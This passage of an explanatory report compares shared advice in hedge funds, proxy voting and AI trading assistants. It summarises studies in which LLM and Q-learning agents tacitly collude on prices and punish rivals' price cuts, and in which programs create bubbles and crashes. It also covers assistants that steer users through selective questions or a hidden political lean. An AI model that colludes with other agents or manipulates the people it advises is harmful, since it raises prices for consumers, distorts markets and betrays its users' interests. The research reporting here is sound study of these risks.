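The hedge funds had studied similar data and bought similar shares, so they ended up in this position without needing to copy one another. Their similarity may have caused no visible trouble until August 2007, and a regulator who looked only at daily prices that spring would have had little warning.

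### Algorithms in the currency market

Computers were also taking over currency trading in these years, but the effects of similarity look much milder there. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2012) examined trading between the dollar, the euro and the yen from September 2003 to December 2007, using data that recorded whether a human or a computer had placed each side of a trade.

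Such records make it possible to detect similar strategies without knowing what the strategies are. If computers place half of all orders and traders are matched at random, a quarter of trades should have a computer on both sides. But if the computers all want to buy at the same moment, they have to buy from humans, and the share of trades between two computers falls below a quarter.

Chaboud and colleagues found that the algorithms' strategies were highly correlated, more so than those of human traders. In the published version (2014), they conclude that the correlation did not seem to make the market work worse, "at least not on average". There was no corresponding rise in volatility. Some algorithms also supplied liquidity by offering prices at which others could trade, which helped remove short-lived patterns from exchange rates.

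The euro, dollar and yen are among the most heavily traded assets in the world, so a group of similar algorithms is small compared with the market it trades in. The averages may also hide rare bad days. Computer-driven hedge funds would also have looked harmless if judged by an average over the years before August 2007.

### What made the difference

In all these cases, many investors acted on a shared source or rule, but the results ranged from steadier prices to enormous losses. Whether the shared rule led investors to trade with or against price movements explains much of the difference. People instructing AI assistants can make this choice without realising it. Robinhood's sample instruction to buy $100 of a stock whenever it falls by 2% in a day trades against the price movement, as a target-date fund does. An instruction to sell whenever a stock falls by 2% is just as easy to write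 and sounds more cautious, but if ten thousand customers gave it to their agents, the first sales could lower the price enough to trigger the rest.

Borrowing matters because a fund that owes money may have to sell at the worst time, whereas a Chilean saver who regretted a switch could stay where she was and wait. Robinhood's first agents had no lender who could force them to sell, but its agents can now trade options, which can have a similar effect to borrowing because a small price change can wipe out the sum invested.

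Whether a trade is large depends on the market it enters. The Chilean funds had to trade nearly two days' worth of normal turnover. If all of the roughly $250 million in Robinhood's agentic accounts went into a company whose shares trade $2 billion a day, it would equal an eighth of a day's turnover. Just 1% of that money would equal more than eight days' turnover in a small company that trades $300,000 a day, four times the Chilean figure.

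Trading slowly can limit the effect on prices, but it helps less when others can see the trades coming. Target-date funds spread their trades over months, which gives other investors time to take the other side, whereas the hedge funds in 2007 had to find buyers within hours. In Chile, the pension funds took about two weeks to trade, but the price jumped on the first day because the recommendation was effectively public. An AI assistant's advice may also be easy to predict, since anyone can open an account, ask the same question and trade before other users do.

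## Voting records: proxy advisers and the funds that follow them

Large investors have bought advice on company votes for nearly forty years, mostly from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. Their votes are a long record of what happens when many participants share an adviser. According to Shu's *The proxy advisory industry*, ISS had 48% of the assets under advice in 2021 and Glass Lewis had 42%. *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (2026) reports that ISS's clients include more than 1,500 institutions that vote at 50,000 meetings.

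### From meeting notice to cast ballot

Once a company announces a meeting and its agenda, the proxy adviser analyses each proposal, applies a written voting policy to it and recommends a vote. Clients get a report with the reasons and a ballot that the voting platform has already filled in. According to *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026), most funds on Glass Lewis's platform let it submit the ballot on a set date, usually four days before the meeting, unless someone at the fund has voted by hand. In records of about 25,000 funds from 2011 to 2017, the average fund submitted 36% of its ballots by hand and left the rest to what amounts to a standing instruction.

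Workload explains much of why funds follow proxy advisers. The fund manager Vanguard voted on nearly 169,000 items in 2018, according to *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?* by John Matsusaka and Chong Shu on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. At five minutes each, that is a year's work for about seven people. Vanguard can pay for it, but a small index fund that holds the same shares has the same items to vote on and a fraction of the income.

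### A duty to vote

American regulators also gave funds a reason to buy voting advice. Brian Daly, a division director at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), recounted the history in a 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*. In 1988, a Labor Department letter about Avon treated voting a pension plan's shares as part of the manager's duty to the plan's members. The SEC adopted the same principle for investment advisers in 2003, and nearly all advisers came to promise to vote on everything. SEC staff letters, since withdrawn, indicated that a manager with a conflict of interest could avoid it by outsourcing the vote to a proxy adviser.

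No rule required managers to buy advice, but following a proxy adviser let them vote, with a written reason for the vote, while spending very little. Daly is a harsh critic of proxy advisers but accepts in the speech that the SEC may have led managers to see the advisers' services as a "de facto regulatory safe harbor".

*Optional Shareholder Voting* (Iliev and Lowry, 2026) compares mutual funds, which must vote, with hedge funds, private wealth managers and other institutions that mostly need not. It covers say-on-pay votes, which are advisory shareholder votes on executives' pay, at 7,021 company meetings between 2023 and 2025. Only 44% of the managers with a choice voted, and a third had a policy of never voting. When managers with a choice voted on small holdings, they backed management 5 percentage points more often than mutual funds did, and 15 to 26 points more often on contentious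 proposals.

In their model, research on a vote is worthwhile when

v × p × S > C,

where S is the value of the holding, p is the chance that research uncovers a problem, v is the proportion by which fixing it would raise the company's value, and C is the cost of the research. If p is 20%, v is 1% and C is $2,000, the holding must be worth more than $1 million. If the bookkeeper's sixty shares are worth $6,000, her expected gain from research is $12. Even that is too high, because the model assumes that the investor's vote gets the problem fixed.

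Investors below the threshold take the cheapest option, which is following ISS for mutual funds and abstaining or backing management for the others. The duty to vote therefore seems to have led mutual funds to follow ISS instead of abstaining or automatically backing management, more than instead of doing their own research. Mutual funds also differ from hedge funds and wealth managers in their clients and business ties, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the duty.

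### Measuring influence at a threshold

In 2010 and 2011, say-on-pay proposals won 93.2% support on average when ISS recommended approval and 68.9% when it recommended rejection. That 24-point gap does not prove that ISS changed any votes, because both ISS and shareholders would object to a bad pay package. ISS made this argument in its own defence in 2012, attributing the agreement to principles it shared with many investors.

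Malenko and Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, found a way to separate the two explanations. In those years, ISS first compared each company's total return to shareholders (price changes plus dividends) with the median for its industry, over one year and over three. It examined pay closely only if the company was below the median on both. Malenko and Shen combined the two comparisons into one number,

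X = max(r₁ − m₁, r₃ − m₃),

where r₁ and r₃ are the company's returns over one and three years, and m₁ and m₃ are the medians. A company with a negative X got the close examination.

Suppose a company's return is 6 points below the three-year median and 1 point below the one-year median. X is −1, so ISS examines its pay. ISS doesn't examine pay at a similar company that finishes 1 point above the one-year median. A difference this small is mostly luck, so pay should be about equally good, on average, on both sides of the cutoff. If shareholder support drops suddenly just below the cutoff, ISS is the likely cause.

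In the paper's graphs, negative recommendations are about 20 percentage points more common just below the line, and average support is about 5 points lower. Only the extra 20 companies in every hundred received a different recommendation, so they must account for the whole difference, which implies an effect of 25 points (5 divided by 0.20). The formal estimate, from 403 votes close to the line, was also about 25 points. Support did not jump at the same line in 2012, after ISS had dropped the rule, or in votes on directors, to which the rule never applied.

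The true figure could still be quite different. Malenko and Shen report that their estimate is significant at the 5% level, so an effect of zero is unlikely, but an effect of 10 or 40 points is probably still consistent with the data. Their method also covers only say-on-pay votes at companies near the cutoff. Earlier researchers, who compared how different kinds of shareholder responded to ISS, put the effect as low as 6 points.

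In this case, the causal estimate and the simple gap are almost equal. Malenko and Shen suggest that ISS's advice may have been unrelated to what large shareholders learnt from their own research, perhaps because ISS applied general rules while the shareholders studied each company. If so, at least one of them was probably bad at spotting poor pay packages, because two competent judges of the same packages should agree more often than chance, even when they work independently. The estimate is too imprecise to show whether the advice and the research were unrelated.

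Shu compared an adviser's clients with other investors voting on the same proposal. When ISS opposed a director, its clients were 20 percentage points more likely than non-clients to vote against that director. The difference for Glass Lewis was 13 points. Investors may choose an adviser whose views they already share, in which case both figures would overstate the advisers' influence.

Among investors who bought advice from both ISS and Glass Lewis, those who voted through ISS's platform agreed with ISS 13 percentage points more often, and those who used Glass Lewis's platform agreed with Glass Lewis 19 points more often. All of them could read both recommendations, so some of the difference probably comes from which one the platform had already filled in.

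### How many funds robo-vote

At an SEC meeting in 2018, one investment manager called robo-voting "a red herring" and said it did not exist. Funds rarely name their proxy adviser, which made the claim hard to check. But Shu noticed that the layout and wording of a fund's Form N-PX, which discloses its votes, reveal which adviser prepared it.

Matsusaka and Shu studied more than 65 million votes by 14,582 mutual funds from 2008 to 2021. They counted a fund family (all the funds of one manager) as a robo-voter if at least 99% of its votes in a year matched its adviser's recommendations. In 2021, 22% of families robo-voted with ISS and 4% with Glass Lewis, while another 6% voted almost entirely with management. Raising the cutoff to 99.9% reduced the combined share of these three groups from about a third of families to a fifth.

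These families were mostly small and cast only about 2% of votes. The winning margin was small enough for them to decide the result in fewer than 2% of elections. The study left out pension funds, which Matsusaka and Shu suspect do a lot of robo-voting.

A fund can also agree with a proxy adviser without copying it. *Funds and Proxy Voting*, by the fund industry's trade association, ICI, reports that 81% of management's proposals are routine votes on unopposed directors or on auditors. If ISS supports management on 95% of items, a fund that always supports management will match ISS 95% of the time without reading its advice. A cutoff of 99% reduces this problem but does not remove it.

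ISS's robo-voters cast 1.1% of votes in 2021, far less than the quarter that Malenko and Shen found ISS could move. The years and methods differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that many investors follow ISS only some of the time. A fund that studies a tenth of its ballots and copies ISS on the rest may well fail the 99% test for robo-voting. Similarly, a count of people who follow an AI assistant on every question would miss those who consult it only when they have no opinion of their own.

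Funds research votes themselves when they have more to gain or can do it cheaply. An earlier study by Iliev and Lowry, *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?*, found that over 25% of funds relied almost entirely on ISS. Funds that did their own research earned higher returns after accounting for risk, though good managers might be better at both investing and voting. ISS had less influence on vote results at companies where more of these funds held shares.

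### Clients with their own policies

Proxy advisers reply that most of their clients do not follow them. ISS's general counsel said that 86% of the shares it voted for clients in 2022 came under the clients' own policies. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern at Glass Lewis, where about 80% of funds, accounting for 76% of the voted shares, received custom recommendations.

Custom policies change how funds vote. Hu and colleagues could not see the custom recommendations, so they looked at ballots that the platform had submitted automatically. Among funds on the house policy, 95.4% of these ballots matched Glass Lewis's house recommendations, compared with 74.5% among funds with custom policies. At meetings with an environmental or social proposal, the custom figure fell to 58.6%. A ballot counts as a mismatch if even one vote differs, so the difference per proposal is smaller. Where the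 institution had made only a few changes to the house policy, 80–90% of ballots matched.

Custom policies also hide some automatic voting from the robo-voting test. A fund that sends out its custom ballots unread will often disagree with the house recommendations, so it looks independent. It is independent in the sense that someone at the fund chose the policy, but nobody there has considered the particular company.

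The evidence on attention is more encouraging. Hu and colleagues treated a manual vote as a sign that someone had looked at the ballot, and found that funds with custom policies concentrated their manual votes on contentious meetings more than other funds did. A policy can settle routine questions in advance and leave more time for a takeover fight, so the crowding-out in Malenko and Malenko's model may not be the only effect. But the funds with custom policies were also larger and may have had better staff.

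Custom policies, like other personalisation based on values, add little information about the company. Suppose two hundred funds set different limits on how many boards a director may sit on. If the adviser's database wrongly lists one director as sitting on nine boards, nearly all the funds will oppose her. Their errors are correlated because they share the database, even though their policies differ.

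The advisers' other defence is that small funds would vote uninformed without them. Many managers who are not required to vote abstain or simply back management, which supports this. The defence is weaker for a large manager that could afford its own analysts.

### Pay packages designed to pass

Companies have good reason to care about ISS's recommendations. If ISS's opposition cuts support by 25 percentage points, a typical 93% falls to about 68%. Under the guidelines that Malenko and Shen cite, ISS might oppose members of a board's pay committee if support had fallen below 70% and the company had not responded adequately. ISS's own recommendation could therefore be enough to trigger its demand for a response. Only 29 of the 256 proposals that ISS opposed in their sample failed, but companies often act before they lose a vote. In Britain, about 80% of companies with more than 20% dissent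 removed disputed pay practices.

Many companies also adapt before advisers issue their recommendations. *Proxy Advisory Firms: Empirical Evidence and the Case for Reform*, a review from the Manhattan Institute think tank, concludes that companies make governance decisions to improve their chances of a favourable recommendation, especially when they design share-based pay plans. The review argues for reform, so it is not neutral, but companies clearly have an incentive to do this. Shu found that investors also influence advisers, who were more likely to change a recommendation after many investors had disagreed with it.

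ISS also sells consulting to companies whose proposals it judges, so a company could buy help with a pay plan from the firm that later advises shareholders how to vote on it. In August 2026, the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter in which it had said it did not intend to challenge ISS under antitrust law. The letter had relied on ISS's assurance that it would not advise on companies' operations, which the department now says ISS does. The department's announcement gives no evidence that companies that pay ISS receive more favorable recommendations. Glass Lewis lists more than 2,300 corporate clients and 1,300 investors, and describes its work with the companies as engagement on governance and disclosure.

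It is unclear whether following proxy advisers' recommendations has made companies more valuable overall. The votes themselves can matter. Malenko and Shen cite research in which companies whose shareholder proposals narrowly passed earned returns 1.3–2.4% higher than those whose proposals narrowly failed. But advice helps only if it leads investors to vote for the right proposals. Matsusaka and Shu (2022) examined votes from 2004 to 2017 and found that Glass Lewis's advice generally moved funds towards the votes that informed funds cast, whereas ISS's more often moved them away. They suspect that ISS slanted its advice to please socially responsible investors, who hoped to sway its robo-voting clients, but call their evidence suggestive. Other studies cited by Hu and colleagues found the advisers' recommendations informative.

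### From one house policy to four

In October 2025, Glass Lewis announced that it would stop issuing a single recommendation on each proposal, starting in 2027. Clients would instead get advice from four viewpoints, oriented towards management, governance, activism or sustainability, according to The Irish Times' *Glass Lewis to end benchmark voting recommendations on proxy issues* (2025). Republicans had criticised the firm's positions on diversity and the environment, and the firm said that one perspective was no longer enough. Cooley's *Glass Lewis Moving (Gradually) to Bespoke Policies Rather Than Benchmark* reports that the firm also said technology, including AI, would ease the change.

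Glass Lewis's change will take longer than the announcement suggested. Cooley's *Glass Lewis Outlines Coming “Multi-Perspective Research” Framework* gives a target of September 2027, after that year's main season of meetings, and the house policy stays in place until then. The firm sent clients an outline in August 2026. According to Goodwin's *Glass Lewis Announces Multi-Perspective Framework* (2026), one viewpoint, called Business Fundamentals, would be flexible about governance standards at companies that had earned shareholders good returns.

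ISS has not gone as far as Glass Lewis. *Glass Lewis to End Benchmark Vote Recommendations in 2027* (Meridian Compensation Partners, 2025) describes new ISS research services that follow each client's own voting policy, but ISS said it had no plans to drop its house recommendations. Braswell and colleagues report that for 2026 ISS judges shareholder proposals on climate, diversity and human rights case by case, whereas it previously generally recommended supporting them.

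Four viewpoints should represent investors' values better than one, but they will improve accuracy less if all four rest on the same Glass Lewis research. A ready-made menu may also encourage automatic voting. In Hu and colleagues' data, funds that used one of the ready-made policies Glass Lewis already offered, such as a Catholic policy or one for public pension funds, mostly let the platform submit their ballots, though only 1.4% of funds used such a policy.

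### How far the comparison with AI assistants goes

Personal assistants could bring shared advice to investors whom proxy advisers barely reach. *The Big Thumb on the Scale* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) cites 2017 figures showing that individuals owned 30% of American shares and voted 29% of them, while institutions voted 91% of theirs. Individuals therefore cast about 12% of all votes. If assistants made voting so easy that individuals voted as often as institutions, they would cast 30%. Most of these new votes would replace abstentions, so little private research would be lost. But if the assistants all gave similar advice, they could decide far more elections than today's robo-voters do.

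Assistants have one clear advantage over proxy advisers in that they can ask any shareholder about her goals at almost no cost. Advisers charge extra for a custom policy, and mostly large investors buy one. The platform evidence suggests that an assistant should ask before it fills in the ballot, because even professional investors who see two recommendations tend to accept the one already entered.

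Proxy advisers differ most from personal AI assistants in accountability. ISS and Glass Lewis publish their house policies, so a company or journalist can dispute a rule before the meetings begin. The advisers' clients are mostly institutions that owe duties to other people and can lose business by voting carelessly. An assistant's vendor may publish no voting policy, and the bookkeeper doesn't have to explain her sixty votes to anyone.

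The same differences would make an assistant's influence harder to measure. Malenko and Shen needed a published threshold, and Matsusaka and Shu needed funds' published votes. Individual shareholders do not file Form N-PX, and a language model has no written threshold separating companies it recommends from those it rejects. If a popular assistant changed a quarter of its users' votes, researchers would need both its conversation logs and brokers' voting records to detect it.

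## Collusion among AI agents: simulations and price records

Colluding agents each hold back from competing as long as the others do, although any one of them could make more in the short run by competing. Each gains because the others hold back. Funds that robo-vote with the same adviser also act alike, but none of them gains from the others voting the same way.

### Holding back and breaking ranks

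Suppose two traders learn every morning that a share is underpriced. Buying it pushes up the price, so the more one buys, the less profit is left for the other. If each buys the amount that maximizes its own profit, they make $16 a day each. If both buy a quarter less, they make $18 each. If only one buys a quarter less, it makes $15 and the other makes $20. These payoffs follow from the trading model that Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, used to test AI agents.

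On any single day, each trader earns more by trading fully, whatever the other does, but holding back can earn more over many days. A trader who trades fully while the other holds back makes $20 that day, but only $15 the next day if the other responds by trading fully too. That is $35 over two days, compared with $36 if both hold back on both days. Economists call this response "punishment", and the expectation of it keeps both traders from trading fully.

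Two timid traders can make the same $18 without any punishment. If both always buy too little because they run on the same cautious model, either could make $20 every day by trading fully, since the other would not react. Two traders who trade fully on the same article also place identical orders, but they make only the competitive $16. Similar orders and high profits therefore don't prove collusion. To test for it, Tran and Yu copy a simulated market, force one agent in the copy to deviate from its strategy for one period, and check whether its rival responds and whether the deviation raises the agent's profit.

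Holding back also slows price discovery. If the share is $3 too cheap, the two traders close $2 of the gap on average when they trade fully, but only $1.50 when they hold back.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

This research began with firms that set prices. Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the fund experiment. Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that the programs settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. They punished price cuts and then returned to the high price. When Tran and Yu forced one such program to cut its price, its rival cut by 1.3 times as much in the next period, and the firm that cut first lost money.

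Collusion should be harder in a financial market, where traders see the price but not one another's orders. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates such a market with two speculators that are given an asset's true value. A market maker sets the price, seeing only the combined total of their orders and random orders from noise traders. Another group of investors ignores news and buys more when the price is low. Each speculator is a Q-learning program that is given the asset's value today and yesterday's value and price, but no information that it has a rival.

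The programs still learned to hold back and earn more than competitive profits, in two ways. In one, there was little random trading and many investors ignored news, so the programs could tell from the previous day's price how hard the speculators had traded. They learned to hold back after a moderate price move and to trade hard after a large one. If one speculator stopped holding back, the price would move a lot, and the other would punish it by trading hard the next day.

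In noisier markets, the programs avoided large orders because of a learning bias, the same hot stove effect that kept the simulated fund's investors withdrawing. A large order loses a lot of money when noise traders happen to push the price in the same direction, and the program then rarely places another. A lucky large order distorts the program's estimates for less time, because the program keeps repeating it until the average result becomes clear. Unlike the fund's investors, the programs make more money because of the bias, since each profits when the other avoids large orders.

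| | Punishment | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arises | Little random trading and many investors who ignore news | Most other markets |
| Effect of more random trading | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Effect of more patient programs | More collusion | Almost none |
| Effect of more speculators | Less collusion | Less collusion |

In both cases, Dou and colleagues found that more collusion made prices less informative and less accurate, and made the asset harder to trade without moving its price.

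It is debatable whether the learning bias counts as collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word altogether, asking, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" Tacit collusion needs no agreement, so the objection fails for programs that punish each other. It is stronger for the learning bias, which Dou and colleagues acknowledge may not count as collusion by Calvano and colleagues' standard. The difference matters in practice because a better learning method can remove the bias. Tran and Yu report that it disappears if the programs also learn what orders they did not place would have earned.

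Tran and Yu's trading programs moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to cartel behavior, but neither reacted when the other deviated. When there was much less random trading, a rival did respond, but too weakly to make deviating unprofitable. Their market seems to have had no investors who ignore news, so Dou and colleagues' theory would predict weak punishment.

More capable programs may do worse things than hold back. In a follow-up study that Goldstein (2026) summarised at a European Central Bank forum, programs that could plan ahead learned to buy together, creating a bubble, and then sell together, causing a crash.

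Slow learning is one reason to doubt that such programs would collude in practice, but trading firms can train their programs in simulated markets, and newer methods are faster. Dou and colleagues' simulations took at least 20 million periods to settle, or more than three years of stock market hours at one trade a second. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that two pricing programs could learn to collude within 50,000 periods. In 36% of Frick's simulations, the programs punished price cuts hard enough to make a one-period cut unprofitable.

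### Language models that set prices, bid and trade

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. The agents could see past prices and keep notes, but could not communicate. Every agent was told to maximise long-run profit. One version of the instructions also included a reminder not to undermine profitability, while the other included a note that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

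Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. The reminder about profitability led to the higher prices, and the two firms together made nearly as much as a monopolist would. The prospect of a price war seems to be part of the reason. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding one, its next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. In a third version, they told the agents to prefer early profits to later ones, which should weaken the threat of punishment, but prices barely changed.

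Small changes in the wording of instructions also affected agents' profits in auctions. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, and the higher bidder won and paid its bid. For an item worth $100, agents reminded that lower bids mean higher profits made an average of $11.50 each per auction. Those reminded that higher bids win more often made 60 cents, close to the zero profit that competition should produce. A retail investor who adds "don't overpay" to her instructions could therefore unintentionally change how her agent competes.

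Fish and colleagues reran the pricing experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, and profits averaged 22% above the competitive level. Tran and Yu ran eight shorter sessions with the same model and found profits 14% above it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 punished price-cutting by matching a forced 10% cut in full, whereas a firm maximizing only its current profit would have matched about 37% of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two sessions, and none of the other eight pricing agents punished price-cutting.

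Fish and colleagues inferred punishment partly from the way an agent's price followed its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent told to care only about the current period. Such an agent has no reason to punish anyone, so the pattern is weak evidence of punishment.

In trading, Tran and Yu found that no model, including GPT-5.5, punished without being told to, and they found no profits above the competitive level. Some models placed orders of nearly the same size in quiet and busy markets, which made them look fiercely competitive in the quiet ones and like a cartel in the busy ones. Incompetence can also keep a market away from the competitive price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that in auctions where both buyers and sellers make offers, LLM agents reached that price less reliably than people did. None of these studies tested the strongest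 models now available.

Training could teach agents to punish price cuts even if nobody intends it. Tran and Yu trained a very small model against a rival that copied its last price, and it learned to keep its price high. Another copy, trained against a rival that kept undercutting it, learned to match price cuts. When they paired each trained model with a duplicate of itself, both pairs charged about twice their costs and made about one and a half times the competitive profit. In the first pair, a firm that cut its price by 10% gained because its duplicate ignored the cut. In the second pair, the duplicate matched the cut and the firm lost money. A regulator who saw only prices could not have told the pairs apart. The result was fragile, though, since only four of nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced it.

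Using different vendors' models does not reliably prevent high prices. Lee put four sellers in a similar market, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and measured how much of a monopoly's extra profit they captured. Four Claude sellers captured 79%, four Gemini sellers 72% and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT sellers captured none, because they mostly charged more than a monopolist would and lost customers. Four sellers each using a different model captured 2%, but two Gemini and two Claude sellers captured 92%.

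These sellers did little to enforce their high prices. After the first thirty periods, Gemini and Claude cut their prices in response to only about one new undercut in five. A seller that dropped its price to 1.50 while the other three stayed at the monopoly price of 2.05 would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. By Tran and Yu's standard, the sellers in many of these markets may have been reluctant to undercut rather than collusive, and a more aggressive newcomer could have brought prices down.

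### German petrol stations and American rents

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which must disclose their prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened after AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017. No public record shows which stations use the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster reactions to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures shifted within four weeks, and about a fifth qualified.

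Clark and Ershov (2023) report that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. Harrington (2024) quotes findings that stations without a local rival gained nothing, and that in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. When they all did, margins rose by almost 40% compared with markets where no station adopted.

Better demand prediction alone should also have helped stations with no rivals, so this pattern suggests weaker competition. In markets where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This looks like punishment for undercutting, although quickly matching a price cut can also be ordinary competition.

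A station might adopt software because its local market is already changing, which would distort the comparison. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software, assuming that headquarters helps with the cost. This works unless brands changed their pricing strategy in other ways at the same time.

Nobody outside the industry knows whether neighbouring stations used the same software, though Harrington notes that a2i Systems' product was widely adopted in Germany. Rivals that share a vendor may not need to learn to punish one another, because the vendor can collect information from all of them and steer them all towards a higher price.

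American tenants make a similar allegation about RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. Clark and Ershov report that by June 2023, plaintiffs had filed more than twenty suits claiming that the software let owners of apartment buildings coordinate on higher rents. The claims illustrate how one vendor might coordinate competitors, but they are not evidence that RealPage did. A landlord could still reject a recommendation and undercut the others, so the effect on rents would depend on how many landlords accept the software's figure by default.

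### Trading and selling votes

None of these experiments or price records involves votes, so the case that AI agents might trade or sell votes rests on theory. In the closest experimental result Lee describes, two LLM firms in a simulated market with two products each withdrew, without communicating, from the product that the other could make more cheaply. Agents that trade votes would make a similar exchange, each giving up the decision that matters less to its principal.

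Suppose a DAO has three members with equal votes, and two proposals. The first would give member A $5,000 and cost B and C $3,000 each. The second would give B $5,000 and cost A and C $3,000 each. If each member votes only for proposals that benefit them, both fail. If A and B support each other's proposals, both pass, A and B gain $2,000 each, and C loses $6,000.

A has a reason to break the deal, because once the first proposal has passed, voting against the second would save A $3,000. The deal therefore holds only if A and B expect to deal again, or if software casts both votes together. Public votes in a DAO make the deal easier to enforce than a secret ballot would, since each agent can check how the other voted. Such deals can also help a group. If each proposal cost the other two members only $2,000 apiece, the trade would leave the three members better off in total, though C would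 still lose.

People can sell their votes without cooperating with each other. Suppose a proposal would move $1 million from a DAO's treasury to one buyer. A member with 0.01% of the tokens would lose $100 if it passed. But if her vote has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the result, selling it costs her only 10 cents on average, so an agent told to maximise her money would accept $1. If the holders of 15% of the tokens vote and all oppose the proposal, the buyer needs just over 15% to win. It could buy those votes for about $1,500 from 1,501 members who each hold 0.01% and wouldn't otherwise have voted. The proposal would then pass, and each seller would lose $99 overall.

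Few people would bother to haggle over a dollar, but agents could do it thousands of times with almost no effort. The hidden votes in Buterin's plan would make such deals harder to enforce.

### Are retail investors' agents too small to collude?

The main objection to fears of collusion among personal trading assistants is that each one controls too little money. An average agentic account at Robinhood holds less than $2,000, which is under a millionth of the daily trading in a stock with $2 billion in daily volume. An agent gains nothing by holding back an order that small, and no other agent could notice if it stopped colluding. The colluders that Dou and colleagues study are a few large, well-informed speculators, and ordinary investors are among the people they trade against.

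Traders also have more to gain from cheating when the group is larger. In the model behind the two-trader example, cheating raises a trader's profit for the day by at most an eighth when there are two traders, but it can triple the profit when there are ten and multiply it by about 25 when there are a hundred. A single cheat would also be harder to detect amid random trading in a larger group.

A shared vendor would weaken this objection if it managed its customers' orders together. Suppose ten thousand customers want to buy the same little-known stock, and the vendor's system makes them all buy less, or more slowly, to keep the price down. The system then acts like one large trader, and it doesn't need to punish agents that deviate because no customer's agent decides separately. Customers might welcome the lower price, but sellers would receive less and the price would take longer to reflect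 the company's value.

Sharing a model is not enough to produce this. Ten thousand separate copies of GPT-6 Luna might all recommend the same stock, but each would place one small order and have no reason to consider its effect on the price. The vendor would have to pool the orders or train its agents to maximise customers' combined profit. Its customers would also need to hold a large share of the money in that market and not override the system's decisions. Even then, a hedge fund that knew the stock was cheap could buy the shares they hadn't bought.

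## Who can steer a delegate: vendors and people who write for it

A vendor that pooled its customers' orders would at least be trying to get them a better price. But vendors also have their own interests, as do the campaigns, companies and publishers whose text an assistant reads.

### Where outside influence can enter

| Point of influence | Who controls it | What the clinic bookkeeper might get |
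|---|---|---|
| Training | The company that builds the model | Advice on Proposition 44 that leans the way the model does |
| Instructions | The vendor, before the conversation starts | A nudge towards a fund whose manager pays the vendor |
| Questions to the user | The vendor | Questions about fees but none about risk |
| Default settings | The vendor or broker | More cash in her portfolio than she needs |
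| Choice of sources | The vendor and the publishers it relies on | A summary based on one side's press releases |
| The text under review | Whoever drafts the measure or proposal | A recommendation that depends on the drafting |

Influence is hardest to notice when it comes through the assistant's questions. If a sponsored fund has low fees but high risk, an assistant can ask the bookkeeper how much she cares about fees and never ask how she would feel about losing a third of her savings. She answers truthfully, and the recommendation follows from her answer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this with simulated shoppers. A mild commercial instruction had no effect, but an assistant explicitly instructed to steer choices through its questions could do so.

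### Models that lean without being told to

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on the effect of a model's own political lean. While Joe Biden was still running against Donald Trump, 695 registered American voters discussed the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo over five exchanges. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone, but their answers favoured Biden whichever candidate the voter supported.

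Each voter divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversation. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4. If each voter is counted as supporting the candidate they gave more points, Biden's lead grew from 0.7% to 4.6%, as 24% of undecided voters moved to him and 4% of Trump's supporters left Trump. Another 240 voters wrote down their political thoughts instead of talking to a model. Relative to this group, talking to a model raised support for Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on which of the three models the voter talked to.

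Llama 3, the model that favoured Biden most, raised support for him among Trump's supporters by 0.8 points, while GPT-4, which favoured him least, raised it by 3.3. Some of Trump's supporters complained about obvious bias, so a slight slant may persuade them more than a strong one.

The guess that one in ten people who consult a chatbot would follow its advice falls between the 4% of Trump's supporters and the 24% of undecided voters who moved in this experiment, although these voters had not asked for a recommendation. If 8% of an electorate had such conversations and the margin among them moved by 3.9 points, the overall margin would move by about 0.3 points, which would matter only in a very close race. The experiment also measured opinions immediately after the conversation, when the effect was probably largest.

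In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025) compared 43 models with legislators, judges and voters. They found that the models looked moderate overall because their strongly partisan positions on different topics offset one another. Such positions might cancel out in a contest between two candidates, but they would not on a ballot with fourteen propositions, where each result counts separately. In the same paper's experiment, voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards its position.

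### Models told to persuade

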